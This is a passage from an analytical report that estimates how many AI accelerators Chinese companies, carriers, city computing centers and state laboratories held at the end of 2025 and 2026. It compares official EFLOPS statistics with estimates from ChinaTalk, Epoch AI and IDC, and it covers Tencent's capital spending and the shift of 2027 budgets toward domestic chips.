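T-Head's newer chips could raise Alibaba's total, but a count for the end of 2025 will miss nearly all of them. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba began renting out large linked systems of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 in August and plans to release the next chip, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects T-Head's supply to grow through 2027 and 2028.

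### Tencent

Tencent's latest capex figure is the most striking and the hardest to convert into a number of accelerators. It was 81.4 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to the Chinese business report *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (第一财经, 2026). The spending covers land, offices and intellectual property as well as computing equipment and data centers, according to *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (东方财富网, 2026).

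Some of the money was for future deliveries. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said advance payments had been unusually high for two quarters but would fall because the company had signed long-term contracts. Its president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices were high in 2026 and 2027 and should fall a great deal in 2028. A sixfold rise in spending therefore implies a much smaller rise in chips.

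The chip estimate also depends on whether it uses reported capex or cash paid. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent reported capex of 13 billion yuan but paid 20 billion, because it typically pays suppliers for servers after 60 days, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. A year later it reported 81.4 billion and paid 65.1 billion. Using cash paid would raise the estimate for the 2025 quarter by 54% and lower the later one by 20%.

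Tencent spent less in 2025 than it had planned, but said it had enough GPUs for its own needs and that the limits mainly affected what it could rent to cloud customers. This suggests it already had a sizeable stock. OODA Loop's *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, summarising a 2025 press report, says Chinese technology companies' Nvidia stockpiles could sustain AI development only until early 2026. Both can be true, since a company can have enough chips for its current products but too few for its next models.

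Tencent has no accelerator business comparable to T-Head, but it backs the chipmaker Enflame. Enflame had made only about 15,000 H100e by mid-2025, so Tencent's position in the table depends mostly on its Nvidia chips and on how many Ascends it bought from Huawei, its largest Chinese supplier in 2026.

### Baidu

Baidu joined the other three in the large Nvidia orders of 2023, but reports on the orders of 2025 and 2026 name only ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu may have bought Nvidia chips in those years too, but probably fewer.

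Baidu's own Kunlun chips, which come from its chip unit Kunlunxin, are better documented. In April 2025 Baidu said it was operating a training cluster of 30,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei*. At ChinaTalk's average of 0.13 H100e per chip, the cluster amounts to about 4,000 H100e, though Baidu's newer chips may be faster than that average. Even if Baidu kept every Kunlun chip that ChinaTalk counts, they would come to only 26,000 H100e. Most of Baidu's upper figure of 110,000 H100e therefore consists of chips from Nvidia and other companies that Baidu may not have.

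### Why cloud market shares are a poor guide

Cloud market shares don't offer an easy way to estimate how the chips are divided, even though a company needs accelerators to sell AI services. KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* shows that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu could each claim to lead the market in 2025 by choosing a different measure.

ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, advertised a 46.4% share of large-model use on public clouds. That share counts only tokens that customers buy, so it leaves out ByteDance's own apps and customers who run free models on rented servers. The research company IDC counted 537 trillion purchased tokens in the first half of 2025, so ByteDance's share would be about 1.4 trillion a day. Around the same time, ByteDance said its Doubao models were handling more than 16.4 trillion tokens a day. Even if usage grew somewhat between the two figures,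 the market share reflects only a small part of the work ByteDance's chips were doing.

Alibaba ranks itself first by total revenue, which includes rented GPUs and other services. Revenue covers more of the business, but it also includes ordinary storage and databases that need no accelerators. KrASIA values the whole market for models sold by the token at only 500 to 600 million yuan, while Alibaba Cloud's revenue exceeded 80 billion yuan in 2024.

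Baidu says it won the most contracts for large-model projects, and the highest total value, in the first half of 2025. These contracts can cover consultants and software as well as computing. Baidu and Huawei also lead the narrower market for cloud services that run on Chinese-designed chips, with more than 70% between them, according to a Frost & Sullivan report described by Tom's Hardware. But by ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's T-Head had made more than twice as many chips as Baidu's Kunlunxin, with nearly three times the computing power. This may be because Alibaba uses many of T-Head's chips for its own services, which market-share figures would not include.

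### Budgets for 2027

The new American limits on remote access are changing what these companies plan to buy. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they do not yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the limits.

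If Tencent moved 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) from Blackwell chips for use abroad to Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, it would get much less computing power for the money. At $40,000 each, it could have bought about 56,000 Blackwells, or 140,000 H100e. At $20,000 each, it could buy about 112,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 56,000 H100e. The stock inside China would grow by 56,000 H100e more than planned, but Tencent would have 84,000 H100e less to use in total.

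Even that assumes the Chinese chips are available. Reuters' sources said production could not keep up with demand. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from some Chinese designers and steered them toward much older technology. Tencent may buy more from Enflame and Alibaba more from T-Head, while ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips as well as buying from Huawei and Cambricon. If output is fixed, bigger orders will mainly raise prices or take chips from other Chinese customers.

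Smaller companies are making the same change. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* describes a Bloomberg survey in which executives expected Chinese products to take 46% of their accelerator budgets over the next 12 months, up from 30%. The survey covered only 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, according to Fortune (2026), so it is better evidence about the customers of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu than about those four companies' own purchases.

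Total spending may fall as well. Three of Reuters' sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Two weeks earlier, Tencent's management had said that quarterly cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027. The two forecasts may differ because cash payments and total spending are different measures, or because the plans changed within those two weeks. Alibaba's Wu said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-center capacity.

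## Official statistics and public tenders: carriers, state laboratories and supercomputing centers

Chinese agencies publish a total for the country's AI computing capacity several times a year. The total was 1,590 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second) at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's annual report, as summarised in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026). At face value, that equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for the in-country stock. The official figure could be a useful independent check because the agencies get their data from the organisations that run the machines, not from chip sales or smuggling cases.

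### Converting 1,590 EFLOPS

The annual report labels the figure FP16, which means operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so the conversion is

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.61 million H100e.

The result would be very different at another precision.

| If the 1,590 EFLOPS are | H100 speed (trillions per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | 989 | 1.61 million |
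| Dense 8-bit, or 16-bit with skipped zeros | 1,979 | 0.80 million |
| 8-bit with skipped zeros | 3,958 | 0.40 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |

The last row is impossible, since the world had bought only about 20 million H100e by then. The second row is harder to rule out, because "FP16" does not show whether operators reported a chip's dense speed or the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises. If half the capacity came from doubled figures, the true total would be about 1.2 million H100e.

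Older official figures counted 32-bit operations, so they look much smaller than the new ones. China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds at the end of 2024, and the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels that total FP32. The industry ministry counted 90 of the 280 as AI computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If the 90 EFLOPS were a 16-bit figure, it would equal only 91,000 H100e, less than the A800s and H800s that Nvidia had legally sold to China by 2023. Much of the almost eighteenfold increase from 90 to 1,590 in a year therefore comes from the change of unit.

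The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur have a better estimate for 2024, which Gu (2025) reports as 725 EFLOPS, or 733,000 H100e if it is also dense 16-bit. They forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, and the official total was 53% higher.

The change of unit may not be complete. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the national method as still converting everything to theoretical 32-bit peaks. That description does not match the FP16 labels on the recent totals, and Li, Liu and colleagues work for a company that promotes its own rival unit. The paper most likely describes the older rules, but some operators may still follow them.

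### Which machines are in the total

Official statistics divide computing power into general, AI and supercomputing capacity, according to Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*. The 1,590 EFLOPS figure should therefore exclude ordinary servers and the national supercomputers. There is no obvious reason for it to exclude old or weak AI chips, and a chip adds the same amount to the total whether it is in use or switched off.

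According to Li and colleagues, operators report every quarter on machines that are running, under construction or only planned. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms. If a fifth of the 1,590 EFLOPS was still under construction or planned, the running machines amounted to about 1.3 million H100e. Some chips could also be counted twice, because a company that owns a data center and a tenant that owns the servers in it could both report them. The total could instead be too low if owners of smuggled chips prefer not to report them.

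The growth of the total gives some idea of how serious these problems are. The June 2025 figure comes from Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, the March 2026 figure from CGTN (2026), and the June 2026 figure from Xinhua (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives the September 2026 figure and a growth rate of 146%, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS a year earlier.

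| End of | EFLOPS | H100e | Added in the quarter (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million | 269,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 542,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.90 million | 293,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 308,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 412,000 |

Operators supposedly added 542,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about as much as Huawei is thought to have made in the whole year, even though legal Nvidia imports had nearly stopped by then. Over the second half of the year, the official total rose by 811,000 H100e, while Huawei, the smaller Chinese makers and smugglers together probably supplied around 500,000.

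Some of the excess may be chips that owners had bought earlier but installed only then, and some probably reflects better reporting. If ChinaTalk's count is right, the official total covered only about 60% of China's stock in mid-2025 (0.8 million of about 1.3 million H100e) and nearly 90% by December. In that case, the official total for the end of 2025 is more reliable than the growth rate, and the 177% growth that Xinhua reports for the year to June 2026 overstates how fast the chips arrived.

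The increase of about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026 is easier to believe, though still high. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, spread evenly over the year, accounts for about 660,000. Smaller Chinese makers, H200s and smuggled chips would have to supply the other 350,000. Agencies also publish different figures. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June from the industry ministry and more than 2,450 a month later from the planning agency. A rise of 265 EFLOPS in one month, followed by 142 in the next two, seems more likely to reflect different counting methods than a burst of construction.

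The official total for the end of 2025 makes it hard to defend an estimate of the in-country stock as low as a few hundred thousand H100e or as high as 5 million, but it is not enough to tell whether the stock was 1.3 million or 2 million.

### Can China reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030?

The industry ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS. The plan doesn't specify the precision, but it starts from the same 1,590 EFLOPS, so the target is presumably also for 16-bit operations. That would be 9.9 million H100e, more than six times the stock at the end of 2025. Reaching the target requires growth of 44% a year.

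As of September 2026, operators still had to add about 7,200 EFLOPS (7.3 million H100e) in four and a quarter years to meet the target, or about 1.7 million H100e a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. If other Chinese makers continue to supply about a fifth of domestic output, China would produce roughly 1.2 million H100e a year and reach about 7,600 EFLOPS, or 78% of the target.

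Chips also wear out. By the end of 2030, most of those in the 2025 total will be more than five years old, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for a typical lifespan. If owners retire all of them, the shortfall will grow by another 1.6 million H100e.

Domestic memory supply is the main uncertainty. In Epoch AI's favourable case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in that year alone, which would be more than enough to meet the target. Large imports would also help, and the ministry could make the target easier to meet by switching units again. Counting 8-bit operations, for example, would double the contribution of Huawei's Ascend 950, which performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

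Money is unlikely to be the limit. Chips equivalent to 8.3 million H100e would cost $113 billion at about $13,600 per H100e, the price implied by Huawei's reported AI chip revenue for 2025. Under the plan, telecom and internet companies are expected to invest 3.8 trillion yuan, about $560 billion, in information infrastructure over the five years. The chips would take about a fifth of that, leaving the rest for mobile networks, fibre and the other parts of the data centers.

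The target seems ambitious but possible, and meeting it would require either much more Chinese memory or renewed imports. It gives little indication of how much capacity would be used for training. At the conference where officials gave the September figure, Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, predicted that inference would account for 85% of AI computing capacity by 2030. The remaining 15% of 9,800 EFLOPS would be about 1.5 million H100e.

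### The three carriers

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-controlled listed companies that have moved investment from 5G networks to data centers. They are the easiest state holders of accelerators to study because they publish accounts and tenders.

China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS of 16-bit AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 94,000 H100e. By July 2026 it had more than 107 EFLOPS, or about 108,000 H100e, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Its capacity is growing more slowly than the country's. It equalled 5.8% of the official national total in December 2025 and 4.9% in June 2026, using the company's July figure for June.

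China Mobile's headline figure for computing capacity includes outside data centers connected to the platform through which it sells computing power. In mid-2025 the total was 61.3 EFLOPS, of which China Mobile had built 33.3 itself. If the self-built share was between 45% and 65% at the end of 2025, China Mobile owned the equivalent of 42,000 to 61,000 H100s. Adding its headline figure to the holdings of cities or cloud companies would count some chips twice.

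China Mobile sought more than 9,200 Huawei Ascend servers in two calls for bids, according to ChinaTalk's summary of Caijing's research. At four to eight chips per server, that is about 37,000 to 74,000 chips. The winners were all Ascend dealers. Chinese articles suggest that 85% of what China Mobile built in 2024 relied on domestic chips.

If these were all 910Bs, they would equal 12,500 to 25,000 H100e, or 37% to 74% of the capacity that China Mobile had built by mid-2025. The tenders are consistent with the reported capacity, which is reassuring because the company produced them for different purposes. But tenders record what a buyer asked for, and the dealers may have delivered late or supplied a newer model.

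The chip count is uncertain even where the capacity is known, because Huawei has not published the 910B's specifications. Li and colleagues use an outside estimate of 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second, give or take 6%. ChinaTalk's conversion works out to about 336 trillion. If China Mobile's 33.3 EFLOPS all came from 910Bs, it would have 89,000 chips by the first figure and 99,000 by the second.

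Spending gives a rough estimate of the other two carriers' holdings. China Telecom planned to invest 37 billion yuan in computing in 2024, compared with China Mobile's 47.5 billion. If their accelerator stocks were in the same proportion, China Telecom would have owned about 33,000 to 47,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The two companies may define computing investment differently, so 30,000 to 55,000 is a safer range.

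China Unicom spends less on computing than China Mobile. In the first half of 2026 it put 37% of its 24.1 billion yuan of capital spending into computing (China Unicom, 2026). That is 8.9 billion yuan, more than 80% above the same period of 2025, when it spent less than 5 billion, or about a fifth of China Mobile's half-yearly rate in 2024. A holding of 10,000 to 30,000 H100e at the end of 2025 seems reasonable, though the upper end assumes that Unicom bought more accelerators per yuan than China Mobile did.

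Revenue would be a much worse guide. Zhitongcaijing (2026) reports that Unicom earned 41.9 billion yuan from computing power in the first half of 2026. At June's Beijing prices, that would rent 860,000 H100s for six months, nearly half of ChinaTalk's in-country total. Most of the revenue must come from ordinary data centers and cloud services.

Together, the three carriers probably owned between 80,000 and 150,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

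### Computing centers run by cities

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 60 AI computing centers in 2023. Caijing counted 27.5 billion yuan for local governments and state-owned companies in 2024, which covered at least 30 more projects. Tao reports that more than 30 cities were building centers in late 2025, with large technology companies and state-owned enterprises leading the construction.

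Most of these centers are small. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) distinguishes clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which developers need to train large models, from small and medium-sized centers with hundreds of PFLOPS of computing power (a PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). A center with 300 PFLOPS has about 300 H100e, or 900 Ascend 910Bs. If the 60 centers of 2023 had 100 to 500 PFLOPS each, together they had only 6,000 to 30,000 H100e.

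The 2024 projects were larger on average, at over 900 million yuan each. If accelerators accounted for 24% to 56% of the budgets, as in the earlier calculation for Alibaba, and a 910B cost $16,000, the 27.5 billion yuan would buy about 57,000 to 134,000 chips, or 20,000 to 45,000 H100e. If cities added as much again in 2025, the total by the end of that year would be about 45,000 to 120,000 H100e. The 2025 addition is a guess, and Caijing's list was incomplete even for 2024.

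The chips are mostly Huawei's, and government policy is increasing its share. The central government's freeze on energy quotas for new data centers allowed exceptions for projects that used Huawei chips in one of eight national computing hubs. Tao reports that data centers with government support must now use only domestic chips, and that projects under construction must replace foreign ones. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large facilities that use domestic chips.

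Cities often do not run the centers they own. In Dezhou, Shandong province, the tender for a center worth about 200 million yuan required one contractor to design, build and equip it, then operate it for at least five years and meet a minimum revenue. Under the same price assumptions, that budget would buy roughly 400 to 1,000 Ascend 910Bs. The city would own the machines, but the contractor would choose the customers and schedule their work.

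Provincial and city totals can make local governments look like much larger holders than they are, because they cover every data center in the area, whoever owns it. Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS of computing power in 2025, over 90% of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Jiangsu had 65.5 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Zheng and Mou, in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, put Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, at more than 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI. One of China Mobile's largest centers is in Hohhot, so the same chips appear in both the city's total and the company's.

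### State laboratories

State laboratories rarely publish what they own, and their best-known machines are now old. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen opened Cloud Brain II in 2020 with 4,096 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 chips. The machine performs about 1 EFLOPS in 16-bit, or 1,000 H100e. In 2021 Huawei and the laboratory trained PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion weights, on 2,048 Ascend 910s. The laboratory later planned a successor, Cloud Brain III, with 16 EFLOPS, or about 16,000 H100e.

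Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2024 technical report on its InternLM2 language models describes tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, or about 320 H100e if they were A800s. The laboratory's engineers could use that many chips at once for those tests. They may have had many more, and may have rented some of them.

These cases support an estimate of about 10,000 to 50,000 H100e for state laboratories, universities and public research centers together. The low end is ten times the size of Cloud Brain II, and the high end is about three times the size of Cloud Brain III. Military and security laboratories could add to this total, but public tenders and annual reports provide no basis for counting their chips.

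### Why supercomputers add so little

China had 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023, according to Hanso. Their machines, some of which have topped world rankings, would barely change a count of AI accelerators.

Scientists use supercomputers to simulate things like weather, the flow of air over a wing or the behaviour of materials. A simulation may repeat a calculation millions of times, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the result. Supercomputers therefore work mainly with 64-bit numbers. Neural networks tolerate much less precise arithmetic, so AI chips work mainly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

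Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016. It has 40,960 processors and a peak of 125 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic. Its processors gain no speed from lower precision, so for AI work the whole machine equals about 126 H100s. Each processor reads about 136 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for an H100.

Newer machines are better at AI. In 2022 Chinese researchers described BaGuaLu, a system they used to train a test model with 14.5 trillion weights on a later Sunway supercomputer. It sustained just over 1 EFLOPS in mixed precision on more than 37 million processor cores. About 3,000 H100s running at a third of their peak 16-bit speed could match that. The researchers had to write much of the software themselves because standard AI tools do not run well on Sunway processors.

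Scheduling is another obstacle. A national center serves many research groups, each of which may need part of the machine for a few hours or days, while a large training run would occupy all of it for months. The government could order the other users to wait, but it would have little reason to do so for the equivalent of a few thousand H100s when the carriers have larger AI clusters.

### The state's share

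| Holder | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Three carriers, own capacity | 80,000 to 150,000 |
| City computing centers | 45,000 to 120,000 |
| State laboratories, universities and public research centers | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Total | 135,000 to 320,000 |

The state directly held between 8% and 18% of the in-country stock, taking ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million as the total, and about an eighth is a reasonable central guess. The ranges for the carriers are better supported than those for the other two groups. The groups probably overlap, since carriers operate some of the centers that cities paid for.

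The table leaves out state-owned banks, energy companies and manufacturers, as well as the army and the police. Corvino's demand estimate, described earlier, included 45,000 H100e in constant use for surveillance, military and industrial systems. Installed capacity for that work might be about 80,000 H100e, which would raise the state's share to between 12% and 22% if none of it is already in the table. But Corvino's figure is mostly guesswork, and private companies run some of those systems.

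The state's share of Chinese-made chips is larger. If these chips supply 85% of its computing power, as reported for China Mobile's 2024 construction, the state holds 115,000 to 270,000 of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese makers, or between an eighth and a third. It would then hold relatively little of the Nvidia stock and more of the Chinese-made chips, which are the hardest to use for training.

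Government agencies can monitor more computing power than they own. Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that by the end of 2025 a trial national platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS but could assign only 96 EFLOPS to users. Those 96 EFLOPS equal about 97,000 H100e, or 6% of the official total. CGTN reports that the platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS by March 2026, about 72% of the country's capacity. In September the industry ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

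Officials can use monitoring to see where the chips are and how busy they are, which would help them plan a large state project. Monitoring does not give them the right to stop ByteDance's jobs and run their own. A platform that can send work to many separate centers is also still very different from one cluster.

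## Adding up the total and measuring its concentration

Published totals for China's AI chips at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Estimate, end of 2025 | What it covers | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, chip count | Chips in China plus chips used remotely | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
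| ChinaTalk, in-country part | Chips in China | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3.0 million |
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold legally to Chinese companies | just over 1 million | |
| Epoch AI, with its smuggling estimate added | The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 1.4 to 2.7 million |
| Corvino, workloads, as published | Chips China has bought | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million |
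| Corvino, counting idle chips once | The same | 1.4 million | 0.9 to 2.7 million |
| Chinese government | AI data centers, read as dense 16-bit capacity | 1.6 million | |

### Which differences are real

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, while ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 14%. The two agree closely on the chips that both count. Epoch AI's ownership data cover only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips, and leave out Cambricon, T-Head and the other small Chinese makers, as well as smuggled and rented chips. With ChinaTalk's figures, three additions turn the narrow count into the broad one.

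| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, plus Huawei's | 1.16 million |
| Add the smaller Chinese makers | 0.20 million |
| Add smuggled chips | 0.45 million |
| In-country stock | 1.82 million |
| Add chips abroad | 1.03 million |
| Accessible compute | 2.85 million |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mainly about smuggling, where Epoch AI's median is 660,000 H100e and ChinaTalk's is 452,000. With the higher figure, the in-country stock comes to about 2.0 million H100e, or 10% of the world total. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the same share had landed in China.

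ChinaTalk's count without smuggled chips is about 1.4 million H100e, less than the government's official total of 1.6 million. Either some owners of smuggled chips report them, or the official total includes machines that were not yet running, or both.

These estimates are less independent than they look in the table. ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei, AMD and Nvidia's China-specific chips from Epoch AI, and those chips make up about 60% of its in-country total. The official statistics and the workload estimate are separate, but only the statistics are firm enough to be a useful check.

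### How wide should the range be?

ChinaTalk's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e matches the sum of its four components' low ends and the sum of their high ends. If the components' errors are independent, this interval is too wide. Each component has about a 5% chance of being below its low end, so the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000.

A common approximation for unrelated errors is to square each component's distance from its central value, add the squares, and take the square root. For the low side of the in-country stock, in thousands of H100e, the distances are 68 for legal chips, 258 for smuggled chips and 344 for Chinese-made chips:

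√(68² + 258² + 344²) ≈ 435

The range is then about 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100e, instead of 1.1 million to 3.0 million. This approximation is rough because the smuggling estimate has a long upper tail and some of the estimates share errors. For example, if Epoch AI has the wrong speed for the Ascend 910C, every total that uses it is wrong in the same direction.

Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty on the high side. A central estimate of 550,000 H100e of smuggled chips, between the two medians, gives an in-country stock of about 1.9 million H100e. If the smuggled amount could range from 200,000 to 2 million H100e, the method gives a total of 1.4 to 3.4 million. The official total makes the top of that range less likely, so 1.4 to 3 million seems reasonable. All these figures use the chips' rated speeds.

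### What IDC counted

According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, IDC counted about 4 million cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. The table compares IDC's figures with the chip counts from other sources.

| Maker | IDC, cards shipped in 2025 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
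| Nvidia | 2.2 million | about 500,000 H20s in 2025 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 800,000 to 805,000 in 2025 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 470,000 in all years |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 200,000 in all years |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 170,000 in all years |
| Other Chinese makers | about 340,000 | 355,000 in all years |
| AMD | 160,000 | 32,500 MI308Xs in all years |

IDC's Huawei figure is within 2% of the estimates by Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis. This supports the higher count of Ascends over the roughly 470,000 inferred from Huawei's reported revenue, though analysts often rely on the same supply-chain contacts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* lists 256,000 cards for T-Head rather than 265,000, probably because someone swapped two digits. The difference is about 1,400 H100e.

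ChinaTalk may have undercounted chips from the smallest makers. IDC's one-year figure for the "other" group nearly equals ChinaTalk's total for that group across all years, and ChinaTalk's data for three of those companies stop in mid-2025. An extra 300,000 chips would add only about 50,000 H100e, since these chips average 0.17 H100e each.

IDC's figure of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is puzzling. Nvidia sold about 380,000 H20s in the quarter to April 2025, perhaps another 100,000 in January, and almost none afterwards. If all 2.2 million cards had been H20s at $12,000 each, they would have cost $26 billion, well above the $18 billion that Nvidia earned from the H20 in total. IDC's figure would also mean that Nvidia's shipments to China more than doubled from the roughly one million that Epoch AI cites for 2024.

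Some H20s sold in 2024 may have entered IDC's count in 2025. The Decoder describes the market as one for accelerator servers, and a server maker can take months to build and deliver a machine. But Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s in total, so late deliveries cannot explain the whole gap. Smuggled chips could add 280,000, by Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, if IDC includes them. That would still leave at least 400,000 cards unexplained, or about 1.4 million if IDC counted only H20s sold in 2025.

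The most likely explanation is that IDC includes weaker Nvidia cards that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk leave out. Nvidia introduced two such cards for China, the L20 and L2, alongside the H20. Chinese companies also run AI models on workstation cards, as their huge orders for the RTX PRO 5500 show. If the unexplained cards average 0.1 H100e each, they would add 40,000 to 140,000 H100e to China's stock, or up to 8% of ChinaTalk's in-country total. Most of this added capacity would be useful for inference rather than for training large models.

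AMD shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. IDC's count of AMD cards for 2025 alone is five times ChinaTalk's count of MI308Xs for all years. At the H20's speed, which is probably close to the MI308X's, 160,000 cards would equal about 24,000 H100e.

Nvidia's share of the market is larger when measured in cards than in computing power. The 1.65 million Chinese-made cards come to roughly 700,000 H100e, mostly from the Ascend 910C. If Nvidia legally shipped 500,000 H20s and 1.4 million weaker cards, those add up to only about 215,000 H100e. Chinese makers would then have supplied 41% of the cards that buyers obtained legally in 2025, but about three-quarters of the computing power. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Huawei overtook Nvidia that year as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips.

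The research firm DIGITIMES uses a narrower definition than IDC. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million. Applying DIGITIMES's growth rate to IDC's number would give 3.9 million chips for 2026, nearly twice the DIGITIMES forecast.

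### The stock at the end of 2026

One forecast, made before the summer of 2026, was that China would acquire chips equivalent to 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. H200s were forecast to make up about 60% of that total. The table compares the forecast with what later evidence supports.

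| Source of chips in 2026 | Forecast (H100e) | Updated range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| H200s imported legally | 480,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 600,000 to 900,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries | 120,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | no separate figure | 120,000 to 250,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 850,000 to 1.67 million |

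The H200 forecast was far too high. China let in only small numbers, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips, as AsiaOne reported. In August, TrendForce (2026) was already calling H200 deliveries highly uncertain and expected Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market that year.

The forecast for Huawei was too low by even more. It assumed an HBM shortage would limit production, but Huawei partly got around this with the 950PR. The upper end of the updated range is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e, and the lower end allows for late deliveries and a shortage of Chinese HBM.

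The two errors roughly cancel in the total, but the mix of chips is quite different. A developer with 480,000 H200s could train models with Nvidia's software, while half of Huawei's output is chips designed mainly to process prompts.

The smuggling range is mostly a judgement. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 480,000 H100e. Several large operations have since been exposed, so the range assumes that the flow fell by between a sixth and four-fifths. The figure for smaller Chinese makers is a little better supported. IDC's figures for their 2025 shipments would come to about 140,000 H100e, and production has probably grown since.

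A reasonable central estimate for the year's additions is 1.2 million H100e, which would bring the stock to about 3.1 million by the end of 2026. China's official total grew slightly faster, rising by about a million in the first nine months.

That total still includes chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. There is no published failure rate for China's chips. If 5% fail each year and nobody repairs them, about 190,000 H100e of the 3.1 million would be gone by the end of 2026. The loss would be small because most of the stock is less than three years old. Retiring all the remaining A100s and A800s would remove another 80,000 H100e or so.

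| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| In-country stock, end of 2025 | 1.9 million |
| Additions in 2026 | 1.2 million |
| Failures at 5% a year | −0.19 million |
| Retirement of A100s and A800s | −0.08 million |
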